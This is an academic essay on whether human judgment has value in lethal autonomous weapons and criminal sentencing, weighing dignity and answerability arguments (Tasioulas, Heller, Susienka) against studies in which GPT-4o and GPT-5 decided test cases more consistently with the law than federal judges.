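The soldier killed by the weapon that his enemy left running therefore lost a chance of being spared. But this can't be the whole dignity argument, because a chance of survival is an outcome, and a very cautious machine might give him a better chance than a frightened infantryman would. In *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, Haiden (2025) imagines a weapon whose highest goal is to protect human life and which would risk its own destruction to avoid killing. If critics like Heyns would still object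 to it, he reasons, their complaint must be that the machine isn't conscious and so can't appreciate that the soldier has a point of view. Haiden doesn't think this shows that such a killing necessarily violates dignity. In his view, people first have to settle how they ought to express respect for conscious life.

Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, doubts that dignity separates autonomous weapons from older ones. He argues that combatants have no moral claim against their enemies not to be killed during combat, and that states already use them as instruments, so it is hard to say what further claim is violated when a machine kills them. He considers the weapons morally problematic because they are unpredictable, but not repugnant. The lack of a claim against being killed does not seem to settle the question, because a soldier who is liable to be killed can still have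 claims about how he is treated. His enemies wrong him, for example, if they mutilate his body after his death. It is still unproved that being killed by a machine violates a claim of this sort.

In its 2018 report, the ICRC cautiously concluded that the ethical concerns, taken together, might rule out autonomous weapons that target people, and might limit those that target objects, depending on the danger to human life. It did not reject all autonomy in weapons, but asked for a close enough connection between what the user intends and what the weapon does. It also described the process as being "as important as the results", which still gives weight to results. Citing the report in support of an absolute constraint therefore overstates the ICRC's position.

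### Bearing the weight of a sentence

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, the philosopher Christine Susienka (2026) argues that someone sentenced to life in prison deserves to have the decision made and explained to him by a person who appreciates what it means for his life, even if software would reach the same conclusions as human experts. She mostly leaves war aside, because judges and doctors usually have more time than soldiers and owe duties to the particular people in front of them.

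Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. A judge bears it when she endorses the sentence as her own and imposes it knowing what it will do to this defendant. If she only reads out a sentence produced by a program, nobody has borne the weight, even if the sentence is right. Bearing the weight is therefore different from being accountable for mistakes, since it can be missing even when no mistake was made.

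The defendant is then denied what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, which people are owed simply because they are people. Susienka argues that software can't show this respect, even if it treats all defendants alike, because it can't recognise them as equals. In her view, it has no emotions or self-consciousness and doesn't share their vulnerability. A judge could herself fall ill or lose her freedom, and so has some idea of what she is imposing.

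Susienka argues that outsourcing a decision also degrades the person who hands it over. Judges and citizens who stop making hard decisions lose the ability to make them, and they stop seeing their society's punishments as their own responsibility. Having to apply a law to somebody also leads people to ask whether the law is good. A judge who has sent dozens of burglars to prison may begin to wonder whether the usual sentence is too long, and juries sometimes refuse to convict under a law they think unjust. If software that predicts what the law requires replaced them, nobody deciding a case would ask whether the law is good.

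These two harms support different requirements. Judges' skills and citizens' sense of responsibility depend on the general practice of human sentencing, and both would survive if software sentenced the occasional burglar. Susienka concedes that the damage may be less acute in a one-off case. Only the harm to the defendant could justify a claim to a human judge in every case, and the defendant may suffer that harm even with a human judge. Susienka says that a life-changing decision about another person ought not to leave us cold, but sometimes it does. A right to a human decision would therefore give the defendant only a chance of the recognition that software can't give.

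Susienka claims this right only in "at least some high-stakes cases". She wants the public to decide which ones, and suggests they are likely to be those about liberty, health and relationships. The burglar's fourteen-month prison sentence would probably qualify, while a dispute over an unpaid invoice probably wouldn't. Even for important decisions, she allows that AI might sometimes be the best option all things considered. She doesn't think we should stop people from having an AI judge if they would prefer one because their country's courts have a history of treating people like them unfairly. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, by contrast, treats due process as something people can't bargain away.

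Her position is therefore less strict than the language of rights and dignity may suggest. A right implies that saving a modest amount of time or money isn't enough to justify replacing the judge. But the right is not absolute if a society may still decide that the alternative is worse. Someone who agrees with Tasioulas that human involvement has a value which can be outweighed could then accept most of what she says.

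### Heller's replies

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that the objections to autonomous weapons rest on a mistake about machines and a romantic picture of soldiers. The mistake, he thinks, is to treat the machine as if it decided the way a person does, when it only carries out targeting rules that people have given it. When it kills, the person who chose what kinds of target it would attack made the decision to kill. If he is right, Asaro's commander has not delegated any authority, and Sparrow's robot is always a tool.

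The ICRC objects that the user of an autonomous weapon approves only a general type of target. Heller replies that armies have fought this way for a long time. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, goes after any submarine it finds within range once a helicopter has fired it. Soldiers also shoot at places where they only suspect the enemy is hiding, to make him move or shoot back, and they use barrage fire to fill an area instead of aiming at anyone in particular.

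His other main reply is that human killing is often remote and disrespectful too. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet can't see the faces of the people below. Heller says the vast majority of drone killings have been "signature strikes" on groups of men whose behaviour fitted a pattern but whose identities nobody knew. Soldiers in a firefight mostly think about surviving, and one drone pilot compared remote combat to a video game. The victims usually can't tell whether a person or a machine aimed the missile. If they could, they might prefer the machine because it would be more likely to kill them instantly.

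The examples show that killing without respect is common in war, but that doesn't make it acceptable. A critic can consistently condemn signature strikes and the drone pilot's attitude as well as autonomous weapons. Heller has shown, though, that the critic can't easily condemn *only* autonomous weapons, and that banning them would leave much of what the critic objects to in place.

His reply about tools also works better for war than for courts. The laws of war generally allow soldiers to attack anyone in the enemy's uniform who has not surrendered or been disabled by wounds, so they may require only a decision about a category of people. A criminal court is supposed to decide about the individual. The legislators who wrote a sentencing rule and the engineers who turned it into software have decided how to sentence burglars in general, without considering the particular burglar before the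 court. Susienka's argument could therefore still be right even if Heller is right about the torpedo.

### Schwarz and Renic's answer

In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), the political theorist Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, who works on military ethics, object that a machine takes over a role that has until now depended on human judgment. They say this objection holds whatever we call the process inside the machine, so critics don't have to imagine that it decides like a person. In their view, programming a weapon whose exact actions nobody can foresee is not the same as deciding at the time to kill. They also think we can learn little from submarine-hunting torpedoes about AI weapons that work from much broader descriptions of their targets.

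Schwarz and Renic answer Heller's example of soldiers firing at a suspected position similarly. The soldier doesn't know whom he might hit, but he understands what a human being is and what it means to kill one. Their argument doesn't depend on soldiers being admirable. They describe the laws of war as rules made by and for flawed people, and they object to Heller comparing those people with machines only on technical performance.

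This answers the charge that critics mistake machines for people. It is less convincing about remoteness, because the officer who activates an autonomous weapon also understands what it means to kill. She just decides earlier, so Schwarz and Renic need to explain why the timing matters so much. The ICRC's account suggests that it matters because a person can still refuse up to the last moment. A soldier firing at a position can stop if he hears a child crying, but an officer who left a weapon running hours ago may not know there is a reason to stop it.

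The possibility of refusal is a real difference, but having a human present doesn't always preserve it. Schwarz and Renic cite reports that people using Project Maven, an American military system that proposes targets, could approve as many as 80 an hour, or one every 45 seconds. That leaves little time for the understanding Schwarz and Renic value. Their argument counts against approving targets this quickly as well as against removing the human altogether.

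Schwarz and Renic also doubt that autonomous weapons will spare as many people as Heller hopes. The doubt is sensible, but anyone who thinks a human must decide *whatever* the gain has to defend that view for cases where the gain is real.

### How many lives the constraint may cost

Suppose an autonomous weapon would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would, even if the soldiers had the machine's advice. The army keeps its soldiers in charge anyway, out of respect for the people it kills. As a result, one more innocent person dies over the whole war. In a second version, a hundred more die, and in a third, ten thousand more.

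Someone who holds the constraint absolutely must say that the army acts rightly in all three cases. Asaro comes close to this when he says that a human must review any machine's decision to use lethal force, even if the machine measurably outperforms people. Heller quotes others who are at least as firm. Daniele Amoroso and colleagues hold that dignity gives a moral reason to forbid these weapons that no technological development could override. Robin Geiss, a legal scholar, suggests that the irrationality of a human decision to kill may be part of what gives it moral substance.

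Courts have sometimes treated dignity as absolute too. As Haiden recalls, Germany's constitutional court ruled that the armed forces could not shoot down an airliner hijacked by terrorists, even to protect people on the ground. But that case involved innocent passengers, whose deaths the state would have been using to save others. The constraint on autonomous weapons mainly protects an enemy soldier whom the army may lawfully kill by other means, and civilians die because of this protection.

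A familiar defence of absolute constraints doesn't apply here either. Someone who refuses to kill one person to stop a murderer from killing two can say that the murderer is responsible for the two deaths. The army can't, because its own soldiers kill the additional civilians. An absolutist could answer that a soldier's honest mistake is a lesser wrong than deliberately leaving the killing to a machine. That may be plausible if using soldiers kills one more civilian than using machines would, but it is very hard to believe if it kills ten thousand more.

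Other opponents of the weapons accept a threshold, or at least don't rule one out. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that autonomous weapons are objectionable because machines can't act for the right reasons. Yet in a passage that Heller quotes, they say that cutting civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 "might very well override" this objection. Sparrow grants that the case for the weapons would be strong if they killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, but he doesn't say it would outweigh the objections. He also suggests that the proper standard for sparing civilians may be perfection, since a soldier who carelessly kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse himself by pointing out that others kill three. This is a fair reply to the soldier, but it doesn't help a government choose between two imperfect forces.

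Asaro's position is less clear in borderline cases. He would let treaty negotiators debate whether to exempt defences against ballistic missiles. These defences shoot at objects, so exempting them need not conflict with his principle about taking human lives. But if they were exempted because a human would react too slowly to save a city, the number of lives at stake would be part of the justification.

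In courts, the test would use wrongful prison sentences instead of deaths. Asaro's principle requires human judges even if software would keep ten thousand more innocent people out of prison. Susienka's concessions would let a society choose the software, as long as it was honest about what it was giving up.

A threshold view avoids the absolutist's conclusion about ten thousand lives, but it needs more detail before anyone could apply it. The example from Purves and colleagues involves 9,000 lives saved, which doesn't settle what to do about one or a hundred. The view also has to specify whether the threshold applies to each attack or to the total. A weapon that spares one civilian in every thousand attacks will save a hundred lives over 100,000 attacks and ten thousand over ten million. If the threshold applies to the total, the constraint could hold at the start of a long war and lapse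 before the end, although nothing about any single attack has changed. If it applies to each attack, the constraint might never lapse, however many people die. To choose between these versions, a supporter of the threshold view has to say how much is lost each time a machine decides and compare that with the lives it would save.

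## The view that human involvement has a value that can be outweighed

Tasioulas treats the removal of the human decision-maker as a loss that a court or an army can weigh against the gains, not as something absolutely prohibited. In his 2019 article, he describes a judge who takes responsibility for a burglar's sentence and can also understand the burglar's situation and feel for him. Even if losing such a judge is a serious loss, he says, the benefits of robot judges or autonomous weapons may sometimes justify it.

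How much the loss of human involvement matters depends on the decision. Tasioulas suggests that the human factor may count for little or nothing in diagnosing cancer, where only accuracy matters. He finds it intelligible to give it weight in criminal sentencing, even if the sentences are less sound overall as a result. The difference seems to be that sentencing, unlike diagnosis, involves evaluating the person. He is mainly concerned with decisions that depend on what somebody merits, deserves or has a right to. Killing an enemy soldier fits this description less well, because the army attacks him as a combatant and not for anything he deserves. Tasioulas includes autonomous weapons among his examples, but his account of the loss suits courts better.

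Tasioulas does not specify how much better the outcomes must be to outweigh the value of human involvement. In his later chapter on the rule of law, he expects the answer to vary by proposal, depending on the area of law, the values at stake and the money available. He sees no reason to think it will favour robot judges in every case or in none.

### Why it matters how a court decides

Tasioulas explains this value by distinguishing first-order reasons to do something or achieve an outcome from second-order reasons to do so in one way rather than another. In his example of choosing a life partner, the reason to choose well is first-order and the reason to choose for oneself is second-order. He calls the view that procedures have no value beyond their results "obviously incorrect". But he still needs to show that a second-order reason applies when a court decides about somebody else.

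His argument for this starts from what law is for. He deliberately chooses ground that favours machines. He sets aside democracy, mercy and the correction of unjust rules, and considers only whether a court applies the law as it stands, which is where a consistent program should do best. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can guide their conduct by law only if it meets certain conditions, which Tasioulas takes from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller. Rules should be general, public, clear, consistent, fairly stable and possible to obey. They should not reach back to past conduct, and officials should act on the rules they have announced.
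2. A legal system that meets these conditions respects people's rational autonomy. This is their capacity to step back from their desires, assess the reasons for and against an action, and act on the judgment they reach.
3. Someone who has planned around the law needs courts to apply that same law, so their decisions must match it.
4. Because matching the law is a way of respecting people who reason, it matters *why* a decision matches. A decision that merely happens to agree with the law respects the burglar less than one that the court reached because the law required it.
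5. Full respect therefore takes a decision-maker who can give the burglar the reasons that produced the decision, answer to him for it, and recognise him as a fellow agent who reasons from the same law.
6. Only a decision-maker with rational autonomy can do all this, and AI systems lack it.
7. A court that replaces its judges with AI therefore loses something, even if every decision matches the law.

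The fourth step is crucial. A critic could accept the first three and say that people who plan around the law only need courts to apply it reliably, so a more reliable machine would respect their autonomy better. Tasioulas answers that predicting an official from regularities in her behaviour differs from predicting her by understanding her reasons. Understanding the reasons should help people work out how a court will treat a new situation. But a machine whose decisions followed from the meaning of the law would also give people this benefit in planning.

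The intuition that treating someone correctly by coincidence falls short of respecting them still has some force. A friend who keeps a promise only because it happens to suit her hasn't treated the promise as a reason. But the comparison is imperfect, because we blame the friend for ignoring a reason she could have acted on, and a simple program can't act on reasons.

### Explanation and answerability

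Tasioulas's doubts about whether machines can explain their decisions come largely from programs that rely on patterns in data. He describes one that learned to tell wolves from huskies and turned out to rely on the snow in the pictures. He also discusses Lex Machina, a system that apparently predicts the results of American patent cases better than patent lawyers do, from data such as the names of the judges and law firms. Lucy (2023), in *Algorithms and adjudication*, argues that most of the virtues of human appellate judging are beyond algorithms. One of the systems he describes predicted rulings of the European Court of Human Rights with an average accuracy of 79%, using groups of words that occurred frequently in the court's cases. None of these programs applied law or any other standard to the case, so none could have given a losing litigant the legal reasons for the result.

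This is out of date as an objection to AI in general, because language models can now state a legal rule, apply it to the facts and answer objections in ordinary words. Tasioulas also worries that a machine's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. Volokh accepts this about his robot judge, but not every machine need have this problem. Researchers could change the facts of a case and see whether the decision changes as the stated reasons imply. If a system passed such tests, its explanation to the burglar might be more accurate than one from a judge who rationalises.

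To be answerable, a decision-maker must do more than explain the decision. She must give the person affected her *own* reasons and take responsibility for it. On Tasioulas's account, a judge commits herself to following the law, to making her decisions match it, and to the claim that the law supports this particular sentence. He thinks people value this even when they strongly disagree with the result, which is partly why litigants want their day in court even when they expect to lose. The people who designed and bought a sentencing program are also answerable, but only to the affected people as a group, and none of them decided that this burglar should serve fourteen months.

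Tasioulas says that AI can't make commitments, because it can't stand back and ask whether to serve a legal system. He extends this to the more general AI that the computer scientist Stuart Russell anticipates, which might single-mindedly maximise the number of paper clips if given that goal. The contrast with human beings is weaker than it was, because language models can criticise a goal as well as pursue it, and they sometimes refuse instructions and give moral reasons for refusing.

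Taking responsibility requires more than refusing an instruction, however. A judge who passed an unjust sentence has to live with having done so, and she can apologise, resign or lose her post. A program's owner can retrain it overnight, and the version that answers the burglar's questions in the morning may not hold the views that yesterday's version acted on. A machine that reasons well could therefore give reasons for its decision, but to take responsibility it would probably also need a lasting identity and something to lose.

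### Shared vulnerability

A human judge could be in the burglar's position. Tasioulas draws on the philosopher David Wiggins, who thinks that a shared human nature helps people understand one another and underlies the solidarity that leads them to condemn treating a person as a mere tool. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) make a related point about democracy, which is that "role-reversibility" is valuable, meaning that those who judge are liable to be judged in turn. A juror who thinks "there but for the grace of God go I" is taking part in a community's self-government. They conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

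This part of the loss doesn't depend on how well a machine reasons, so progress in AI hasn't made the claim outdated. A program might describe prison more accurately than any judge could, but it can't be sent there. It is harder to say whether a machine's lack of this vulnerability matters. Susienka treats vulnerability as part of what enables a judge to recognise the defendant as an equal. But a well-paid judge is unlikely to be charged with burglary, so her vulnerability may not mean much to a defendant accused of it.

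Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility serves further ends, and that a democracy with AI judges may be able to achieve those ends without it. If one such end is to stop judges from imposing punishments they would never accept for themselves, it might be enough for the legislators who set the punishments to be judged by the same program when they break the law.

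The reply is weaker if role-reversibility matters as a form of equality in which anyone who holds power over others is also subject to it. A robot judge does not outrank the burglar, which is roughly why Sparks and Jayaram welcome automation. But the people who control the program have power over the burglar, and some of them may never be subject to its decisions.

### Mercy

Sentencing law usually leaves judges a range of reasonable sentences, say twelve to sixteen months for the burglary. Some people think that offenders who commit the same wrong must get exactly the same punishment, and a program is well suited to that. Tasioulas sees value in a judge who chooses twelve months, perhaps because she hopes that the burglar has repented. He describes her leniency as a kind of gift from one person to another that expresses her values and character. He says a robot has no values or character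 of its own to express. That claim is somewhat weaker now that developers can train language models to display a fairly stable character, though a critic could say that the character belongs to the developers.

Mercy can look like noise, which is unwanted variation between decisions in similar cases. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, who wrote a book about noise, want legal systems to do much more to control it. Tasioulas thinks they are wrong to imply that discretion is noisy in itself, because a judge who reliably departs from a rule for good reasons isn't adding noise. He points out that the law can even list such reasons, as when sentencing guidelines treat repentance as a ground for leniency.

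This is a good defence of mercy but a weaker defence of human judges. If mercy responds to reasons, a machine that reasons well could find the same reasons and pass the same sentence. If mercy is a gift beyond what the reasons require, perhaps only a person can give it, but then an equally repentant burglar may get sixteen months from the same judge, and it is hard to see how she could justify the difference to him.

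Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, hold that mercy is impossible to automate even in principle. They say that role-reversibility facilitates mercy. It seems plausible that mercy comes more easily to somebody who could be in the dock, but that doesn't show that nothing else could be merciful. A machine could at least be lenient, and a burglar it spared would go home on the same day as if a judge had spared him. He would not have the knowledge that somebody had *chosen* to spare him, though. A society could preserve some of this by leaving pardons to human officials, so mercy is easier to separate from judging than answerability is.

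### A judge who always follows the program

The value of answerability is easier to see when the results are the same with and without it. One judge might consider each case and decide on a sentence, while another enters the facts into a program that is exactly as good at sentencing as the first judge, and always adopts its answer. Both would give the same burglar fourteen months.

The judge who follows the program is human. She could go to prison herself, she has the power to be merciful, and she has heard the evidence. Her courtroom therefore has a human presence and shared vulnerability, but nobody in it has judged that this burglary deserves fourteen months. If the burglar asks why he didn't get twelve, she can explain why she trusts the program, but she has no reason of her own for the sentence. She would be to blame for following the program if she had good reason to distrust it. If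 the program had a hidden racial bias, her sentences would be biased too, even if she weren't prejudiced herself.

Another objection, that her court punishes the burglar without condemning him, seems to go too far. The offender, the victim and the public do learn from the length of a sentence how serious the court thinks the crime was, and this judge has formed no view about that. But she knows what the burglar did and can sincerely tell him that it was wrong. Judges already impose fixed fines and mandatory prison terms that they wouldn't have chosen, and few people would say that they only pretend to condemn the offender. Similarly, a government can sincerely apologise to people it has wronged and use a formula to set the compensation.

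Still, fixed fines differ from the program's sentences in that legislators chose the amount of the fine and can defend it in public, whereas nobody chose the burglar's fourteen months. If the judge read the program's reasons, tested them and came to agree with them, the sentence would be her own. In practice, judges might not do this if they came to rely too heavily on the software.

Suppose the court now dismisses her and lets the program sentence the burglar directly. He loses a judge who shares his vulnerability and who might one day decide to think for herself, but he had already lost a judge who could answer for the sentence. Someone who opposes robot judges because they can't answer for their sentences should therefore object almost as strongly to this human judge. Anyone who finds her acceptable needs another reason to oppose robot judges.

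### Whether the loss is only nostalgia

Tasioulas cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who found that offenders she had worked with preferred a human judge to an algorithm, even knowing that the human might make more errors. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein say that some of the resistance to algorithms comes from officials, who enjoy using their judgment and feel like cogs in a machine without it. That would be a poor reason for keeping human judges, but the offenders' preference is harder to dismiss because they would suffer from the errors themselves.

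Dhami herself disagrees with the offenders, while Tasioulas sees "more than a grain of wisdom" in what they want. Their preference is suggestive but limited evidence. It doesn't show how many extra errors they would accept, and some of them may have wanted a human judge only because they hoped a person would be easier to talk into a shorter sentence.

A sceptic can apply the same reasoning to most of the loss. Explanations help people to challenge mistakes, vulnerable judges may take more care, and mercy softens harsh rules. These effects belong in a comparison of how well judges and machines perform, so including them in the value of the human factor as well would count them twice. The remaining loss is whatever is missing from the courtroom of the judge who follows the program. Many people will feel that something is missing there, but they will probably object to it less strongly than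 to a faceless machine that imprisons people for reasons nobody can state. The remaining value is therefore likely to be real but smaller than the first reaction suggests.

Sceptics also point out that judges often fail to explain their decisions honestly or to answer for them. Tasioulas replies that human judging at least makes these things possible, so people can reasonably hope for them. But a hope that courts rarely fulfil can't be worth as much as actual honesty and accountability, so his reply preserves only part of the value of human judging.

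In *Commentary on John Tasioulas*, Stern (2024), a judge on the New South Wales Court of Appeal, notes that juries give no reasons and that nobody can test whether they followed the judge's directions. Society accepts them anyway, so Stern suggests that the real trouble with machines may be the absence of a human and moral framework rather than their failure to explain. Juries count against treating explanation as essential. They are less of a problem for Tasioulas's idea that judge and judged should recognise each other as fellow reasoners, because he regards the jury as a way of bringing ordinary citizens into that relationship. However, people may accept juries merely because they are familiar, or because they protect defendants against the state.

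The value of a human decision also depends on the court. Stern thinks the comparison with AI may need to be reconsidered where governments encroach on judges' independence, because a judge's published reasons may then conceal political ones. Tasioulas similarly accepts that the value of mutual recognition can shrink, or perhaps disappear, if decisions systematically depart from the law or the law itself is grossly unjust. A burglar in such a country might lose very little by being judged by a machine. But Stern adds that the government might also influence the machine's design.

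### Whether a court may trade a wrong for a benefit

Defenders of a constraint think that Tasioulas concedes too much. If the machine's decision wrongs the burglar, they can say, the court may not weigh that wrong against benefits to other people. Tasioulas is open to this objection because he connects the value of human judges with dignity, which many philosophers think nobody may trade for other benefits. His 2019 article also leaves open whether the human factor is one reason among others or the basis of an obligation. He mentions a proposal by the Rathenau Institut, a Dutch research institute, for a human right to meaningful human contact. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez claim there is a "deontic reason", one based on duty rather than results, to keep some human judgment even if machines prove superior "in every utilitarian sense". But such a reason can be very strong without being absolute.

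Tasioulas could reply that a court can fail to respect people whether it keeps human judges or replaces them. On his own account, a court respects people's autonomy by applying the law around which they have planned, so it fails to respect someone who kept within the law and goes to prison anyway. If human judges imprison more such people than a machine would, a court that keeps human judges accepts one failure of respect to prevent another. The innocent prisoner seems to have a graver complaint than a burglar who received the right sentence from a machine. Calling the judges' errors honest mistakes doesn't fully answer that complaint, because a court that knows its judges make more mistakes than a machine would is deliberately choosing to keep them.

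It also matters who benefits. If a robot judge is more accurate, every defendant gives up a human decision for a smaller risk of an unjust sentence. The court can justify this exchange to each of them, including the burglar, without appealing to anyone else's interests. If the machine is only cheaper, the burglar bears the loss and taxpayers get most of the gain, so the objection is more serious. In war, the enemy soldier loses the human decision and the civilians around him become safer. The army can't tell him that he stands to benefit too, unless its weapon is also better than a human soldier at recognising his surrender.

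## Whether machines decide legal cases better than judges

The more often judges make wrong decisions now, the more an accurate robot judge would reduce a defendant's risk of one, but courts seldom find out when a decision was wrong. Nobody can check the burglar's fourteen-month sentence against a known correct one. It is easier to find out whether judges agree with one another.

### How much judges disagree

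In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) call unwanted variation between judges "noise". Bias, by contrast, pushes decisions in one direction. If the right sentence for a burglar is fourteen months, and one judge would give ten months and another eighteen, both judges are wrong even though their average is correct. Kahneman explained in Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that nobody can identify noise in a single judgment, only by comparing the decisions of people who do interchangeable work.

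Clerks often assign American asylum cases to judges at random, so researchers can compare how different judges decide broadly similar cases. *Refugee Roulette*, the best-known study, by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), covers 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges. In Miami, a Colombian applicant had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building.

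These figures imply a minimum number of errors. If both judges had decided the same 100 Colombian claims, one would have granted about 5 and the other about 88, so they would have disagreed on at least 83. If every claim has one right answer, one of them would have been wrong in each disagreement, making at least 83 errors in 200 decisions. These two judges were the most extreme pair, and the calculation doesn't show which of them made more of the errors. But the disparity extended well beyond them, with half of the Miami judges granting Colombian claims at rates more than 50% above or below the court's average.

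Differences in the cases explain only part of the variation. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, used statistical controls to compare similar applicants in 19 immigration courts. In 14 of them, people who had applied for asylum on their own initiative were still at least four times more likely to succeed before the most generous judge than before the strictest.

The gaps between judges have persisted. *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), by the immigration data research project TRAC, reports that individual judges' grant rates over six years ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% in San Francisco and from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York. These figures are weaker evidence of noise than the Miami comparison because they cover each judge's whole caseload, and a judge who mostly hears detained applicants without lawyers may have good reasons to refuse more of them.

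By June 2026, after the government had replaced much of the bench, immigration judges were denying 94% of asylum claims, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). Three-quarters of the 130 judges who had served throughout the previous six years had also become stricter. With denial rates this high, judges have much less room to differ, so noise has probably fallen. But the decisions haven't necessarily become more accurate, because wrongly refusing a refugee is still a mistake even if every other judge would have refused her too.

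The same caution applies to machines. Using one program for every case would remove the differences between judges, which would benefit people who now are assigned a strict judge. But that consistency would not show that the program's decisions were right.

### GPT-4o and the war crimes appeal

Researchers can study correctness by inventing a case in which the law points to a particular answer. In 2016, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published an experiment in which 31 US federal judges each had an hour to decide an appeal closely based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A senior commander had supported an army that committed war crimes, and a trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting those crimes. The judges had to decide whether the prosecution needed to prove that he had directed his help specifically towards the crimes.

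Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received an earlier ruling that specific direction was unnecessary, which supported the conviction, and others received one that required it, which supported reversal. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation after the war, or a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. His later conduct should have had little or no bearing on whether he had aided the crimes.

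In *Judge AI*, the legal scholar Eric Posner and his co-author Shivam Saran gave this appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. They ran each of the four versions 25 times and compared the results with those of the judges and of law students whom Spamann and Klöhn had tested later. The differences they report imply roughly these shares of convictions upheld:

| Who decided | Precedent supports conviction | Precedent supports reversal |
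|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | 65% | 86% |
| Law students | 92% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 76% |

The judges upheld the conviction *more* often when the precedent was against it, although with only 31 judges this could easily be chance. They were also harder on the unrepentant defendant. GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the precedent supported conviction but the defendant was sympathetic. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while only about 40% of the judges did. No judge mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, and three gave reasons that supported the opposite result, which GPT-4o never did.

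The table also shows that GPT-4o followed precedent less faithfully than a summary of the study might suggest. When the precedent supported reversal, the model still upheld the conviction about three-quarters of the time, more often than the students did. It may have generally tended to side with the lower court.

Sympathy's lack of effect on GPT-4o's decisions may also be partly an artefact of the test. GPT-4o couldn't take in the full trial judgment, so it worked from summaries that may have left out some of what made the defendant sympathetic. When Posner and Saran repeated the test on models that could read everything, sympathy made no difference to Gemini 3 Pro's decisions, Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was harder on him at one of its two settings. Most of the models still decided more like the students than like the judges.

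### GPT-5 and the car accident

A war crimes appeal is an unusual case for a federal judge, so in *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment by Daniel Klerman and Spamann with 61 federal judges that used a more ordinary case. In the case, a woman is severely injured while her friend is driving, and a court values her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Kansas law then capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska had no cap. The judge had to decide which state's law applied.

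The answer depended on where the court sat. Wyoming has a simple rule that courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a vaguer standard, under which courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both friends lived at the time of the accident. They also varied which state was the home and which was the scene of the accident, and whether the victim or the driver was more sympathetic, making eight versions.

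GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, 25 for each version. The judges chose it 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Sympathy had no clear effect on either.

The judges' errors, which make this gain look huge, were very unevenly spread. Of the 13 judges who sat in Wyoming, 10 followed the rule, and two of the other three relied on a public policy exception to avoid the Kansas cap. The 48 judges who sat in South Dakota made 26 of the 29 errors. Posner and Saran doubt that all 26 were errors, because the South Dakota standard tells judges to consider several connections and perhaps allows them to depart from the law of the shared home. One judge seems to have made defensible use of this vague standard by choosing Kansas law because the friends had rented the car there, the accident happened there, and the victim was treated there.

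Other decisions are harder to defend. In 14 of the 26, the judge wrote that the friends lived in different states, overlooking that the legal test is where they lived when the accident happened, not where one of them moved afterwards. So at least 14 of the 61 judges, nearly a quarter, made what most lawyers would recognise as a mistake. GPT-5 never made it. The judges had only 50 minutes and no clerks, so they might do better in a real court, but this is still fairly strong evidence that a good model can avoid a kind of mistake that experienced judges often make.

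Performance varied a great deal between models:

| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-4.1 was perfectly consistent but wrong in half of the cases. It followed the South Dakota standard every time and never followed the Wyoming rule, apparently because it applied the law of the friends' home state regardless of where the court sat.

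### Whether following the law makes a better judge

Posner and Saran distinguish formalists, who apply the legal rules whatever the consequences, from realists, who think judges do and perhaps should also respond to morality and policy. They don't conclude that GPT-5 is a better judge than the humans.

The damages cap is their best example. The law required the cap in 46% of the judges' cases, but the judges applied it in only 31%. The numbers are too small to prove that the judges were avoiding the cap, but a judge who has just read about the victim's injuries might well think it unjust to take away two-thirds of her compensation. In 2019, after the judges had taken part, the Supreme Court of Kansas struck down the cap as a violation of the right to a jury trial. Courts in other states have struck down similar caps on various grounds. If judges had always applied such laws without question,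 some of the caps that were struck down might still be in force.

However, a litigant has no say in a judge's moral views and may not know what they are. The driver, who would have had to pay roughly half of the $750,000 himself, was entitled to the cap if Kansas law applied. If the judge refused to apply the cap because she thought it unfair, but wrote an opinion about the friends' home state, he could not respond to her real reason.

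Posner and Saran also argue in *Judge AI* that if GPT-4o's stricter rule-following made it a better judge, law students must be better judges than professionals too, since they also followed the law more strictly. They think this is absurd, but the inference doesn't seem to follow. Students could be better at one narrow task, such as ignoring a defendant's remorse when the only question is what the prosecution must prove, without being better at running a trial or handling a case the rules don't cover. Nor does the experiment show that experienced judges are wise when they depart from the law. They were more likely to uphold a conviction when precedent was against it, and it is hard to see how that could be wise.

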